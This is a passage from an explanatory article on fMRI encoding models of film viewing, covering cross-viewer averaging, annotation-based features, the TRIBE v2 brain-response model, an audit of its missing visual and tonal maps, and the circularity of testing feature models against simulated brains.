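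Familiarity matters most for the main film dataset, because its participants know the characters of *Friends* well. A model that receives only the last 20 seconds of film has no access to old episodes, although it may have learned their plots from text during training. When long-window brain areas respond to a joke that depends on an old episode, the model's prediction score may be low because it was not shown that episode, rather than because it lacks a feature.

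### Viewers who understand the same scene differently

Two people can pay equal attention to a scene and interpret it differently. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* cites evidence that empathy, political beliefs and cognitive abilities affect people's brain responses to the same story. Changing what people expect before a story begins can also alter their responses.

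Averaging across viewers hides such differences. Suppose an area's signal rises in viewers who want the burglar to succeed and falls by the same amount in viewers who want him caught. With three viewers on one side and one on the other, the average response is half the size of each individual's. With two on each side, it is zero, and the failing-plan feature would appear to predict nothing even if it predicted every viewer's response perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of seven omni models averaged the responses of four people, so its scores favour features to which all four responded alike.

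Averaging responses across people may lose the most information in the default mode network. *The neural correlates of shared and individual experience* starts from the hypothesis that this network matters more for each listener's individual experience, while auditory and attention networks support the experience listeners share. If so, averaging reduces noise in sensory areas but discards much of the relevant response in the areas where claims about plot need to be tested.

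Fitting a separate encoding model to each person avoids averaging across people, but few people have been scanned for long enough. Datasets with hundreds of people usually contain about an hour of data from each, which is too little to fit thousands of weights reliably.

### Features that people can read

*Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* provides a benchmark for how well an ordinary description of a film predicts brain responses, using data from people aged 5 to 22 who watched *The Present* and part of *Despicable Me*. Its banded ridge regression combined visual features from an early layer of AlexNet, machine-written scene descriptions, and six social measures, including human and machine ratings of how pleasant the scene was and how much it revealed about the characters' minds.

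The visual features predicted activity across most of the cortex. The descriptions predicted activity in fewer areas, mainly visual and attention areas, with some effects near the right temporoparietal junction. The social measures did not significantly predict activity in any area. This does not show that the brain ignores social content, because the descriptions also mentioned people and what they were doing, so they may have explained the same variance, and the two clips together lasted only about 13 minutes.

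The ratings did correlate with brain activity when the researchers tested them separately, but the pattern often differed between films. For pleasantness, human ratings agreed with the model Qwen3-VL's ratings on only one brain area across three films, and with the other model LLaDA-V's on none. In *The Present*, pleasant moments went with lower activity across the default mode network, while in *Partly Cloudy* nearly all the correlations were positive. An encoding model fitted to one of these films could easily fail on the other, even with perfect ratings.

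Human ratings can therefore act as a control in a test of the failing-plan feature. Researchers could ask people to mark every failing plan, correct for their reaction time, and check whether the marks predict responses in the chosen brain area to new film. If the marks do and the model's feature does not, the result counts against the claim about the feature. If neither does, the label may be wrong, the area may not respond to failing plans, or there may be too little data, and the test can't tell which. Machine annotations are cheaper, but using Qwen3-VL's ratings to check a feature of another Qwen model would partly compare the developer's models with each other.

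### Predicted brains in place of scans

Scanning people is slow and expensive. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model of brain responses meant to replace participants. It takes video, sound and text and predicts the BOLD signal at 20,484 points on the cortex, as well as in deeper structures. Like the first TRIBE, it uses features from V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama 3.2.

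The full dataset has more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, but most of these people's recordings were used only to test the model. The main training used 452 hours from 25 people, more than half of it from the four Algonauts participants. The other 695 people provided 666 hours, a little under an hour each. TRIBE v2 has an output layer for people outside its training data, which predicts a typical response. For the films in the Human Connectome Project, this prediction correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as high as the correlation for the median participant's own recording.

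TRIBE v2 also reproduces several classic results from experiments unlike its training films. d'Ascoli and colleagues showed the model still pictures for one second each and compared the predicted responses with real recordings. Faces, places, bodies and written characters each activated the area known to respond most strongly to them. The model also predicted stronger responses to speech than to other sounds in the main language areas, and more left-sided activity for sentences than for word lists.

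Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested TRIBE v2 on an earlier study in which people looked at two kinds of chart. The model predicted the correct direction for 11 of 14 differences in the cortex. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time, but the differences are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The original participants were also answering questions about the charts, and there is no straightforward way to give TRIBE v2 such a task. Nasirzadeh Orang and While rightly treat the agreement as a test of TRIBE v2 and not as independent confirmation of the human results.

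### An audit of TRIBE v2

These successes mostly concern what kind of thing is on the screen. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested three other well-known properties of sensory cortex. Early visual areas contain a map of the visual field, primary auditory cortex contains a map of tones from low to high, and area MT+ responds strongly to motion. Strawa wrote down the hypotheses before running the model, and also tried the analysis on artificial brains with and without planted maps, where it recovered the planted ones.

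| Test | Artificial brain with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the screen (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with the human map of angle around the centre of gaze | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Spread of preferred tones in auditory cortex | 2.0 octaves | 0.14 octaves |
| Stronger response to moving dots in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

TRIBE v2 had no usable map of visual position and no map of tones, but it placed motion responses correctly. Of the 1% of cortical points that responded most selectively to motion, 22% were in the motion area MT+, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. This share fell to 11% when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the test videos. A silent track contains no information about motion, so the size of a predicted response can depend on details that should not matter.

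The result for distance from the centre of the screen was less clear. TRIBE v2's map did not match the human map with the standard test pattern of expanding rings, but it did when Strawa changed the size or shape of the rings. A real map of position should not depend on how researchers draw the rings. Strawa suggests that TRIBE v2 was responding to some overall property of the image that changed with the rings.

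The visual map is probably missing because TRIBE v2, like the first TRIBE, averages V-JEPA 2's vectors over all patches of the picture. In the annotation study, AlexNet features averaged over the picture similarly explained little in visual areas. Keeping their spatial layout improved the prediction substantially, although that version also had twice as many features. Strawa did not change TRIBE v2's averaging step, so this explanation remains an inference. The averaging can't explain the missing tone map, because the sound features don't pass through that step. Possible causes there include training sounds that were mostly speech and film soundtracks, the sound network itself, and the way TRIBE v2 combines its features.

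### Why a simulated brain can't check its own ingredients

TRIBE v2 gets all its visual information about a film from V-JEPA 2. If V-JEPA 2 doesn't encode something visible in the film, TRIBE v2's predicted brain responses can't reflect it either, unless the sound or transcript reveals it. Researchers therefore can't detect such an omission if they use these predictions in place of new scans to test whether V-JEPA 2 represents what the visual cortex represents.

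Suppose motion and failing plans are uncorrelated in a silent film, and a real brain area responds equally to both, but V-JEPA 2 represents only motion. The simulated area will then respond only to motion. The table shows the prediction scores three video models would get without noise.

| What the video model represents | Real brain area | Simulated brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Motion only, like V-JEPA 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
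| Failing plans only | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

V-JEPA 2 scores worse than a model that represents both properties when tested on the real area, but both get a perfect score on the simulated area, where a model that represents only failing plans looks useless. Adding more simulated viewers or more hours of film would not help, because every prediction would still leave out the real area's response to failing plans.

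Brain data simulated by TRIBE v2 can also make a true claim look false. V-JEPA 2 produces a separate vector for each patch of the picture, so its vectors can distinguish an object on the left from one on the right. TRIBE v2 loses that difference when it averages the vectors across patches. If researchers tested V-JEPA 2's position features against the simulated visual cortex, the features would seem to have no counterpart in the brain, although real visual cortex contains a detailed map of position.

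The simulated responses contain some real evidence, because TRIBE v2 learned from recordings that motion features predict MT+ better than they predict most other areas. But that evidence comes from the training scans, and researchers can test V-JEPA 2 against those scans directly, with a simple readout and the usual controls.

Testing an omni model such as Qwen2.5-Omni is less circular, because TRIBE v2 doesn't contain that model. But TRIBE v2 does contain a Llama network, which takes up to 1,024 preceding words of the transcript as input. If a Qwen feature for failing plans predicted activity in the simulated default mode network, the reason might be that Qwen and Llama had learned similar things from similar text. Using *Friends* would add another problem, because TRIBE v2 was trained on fMRI recordings of people watching it.

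Simulated responses are more useful for planning a study. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using TRIBE v2 to pilot experiments. Researchers could use it to find scenes in which failing plans and tense music should produce different responses, then scan people watching those scenes. They should also keep some scenes for which TRIBE v2 predicts no difference, because these will include some of the most informative ones if the model can't represent a failing plan.
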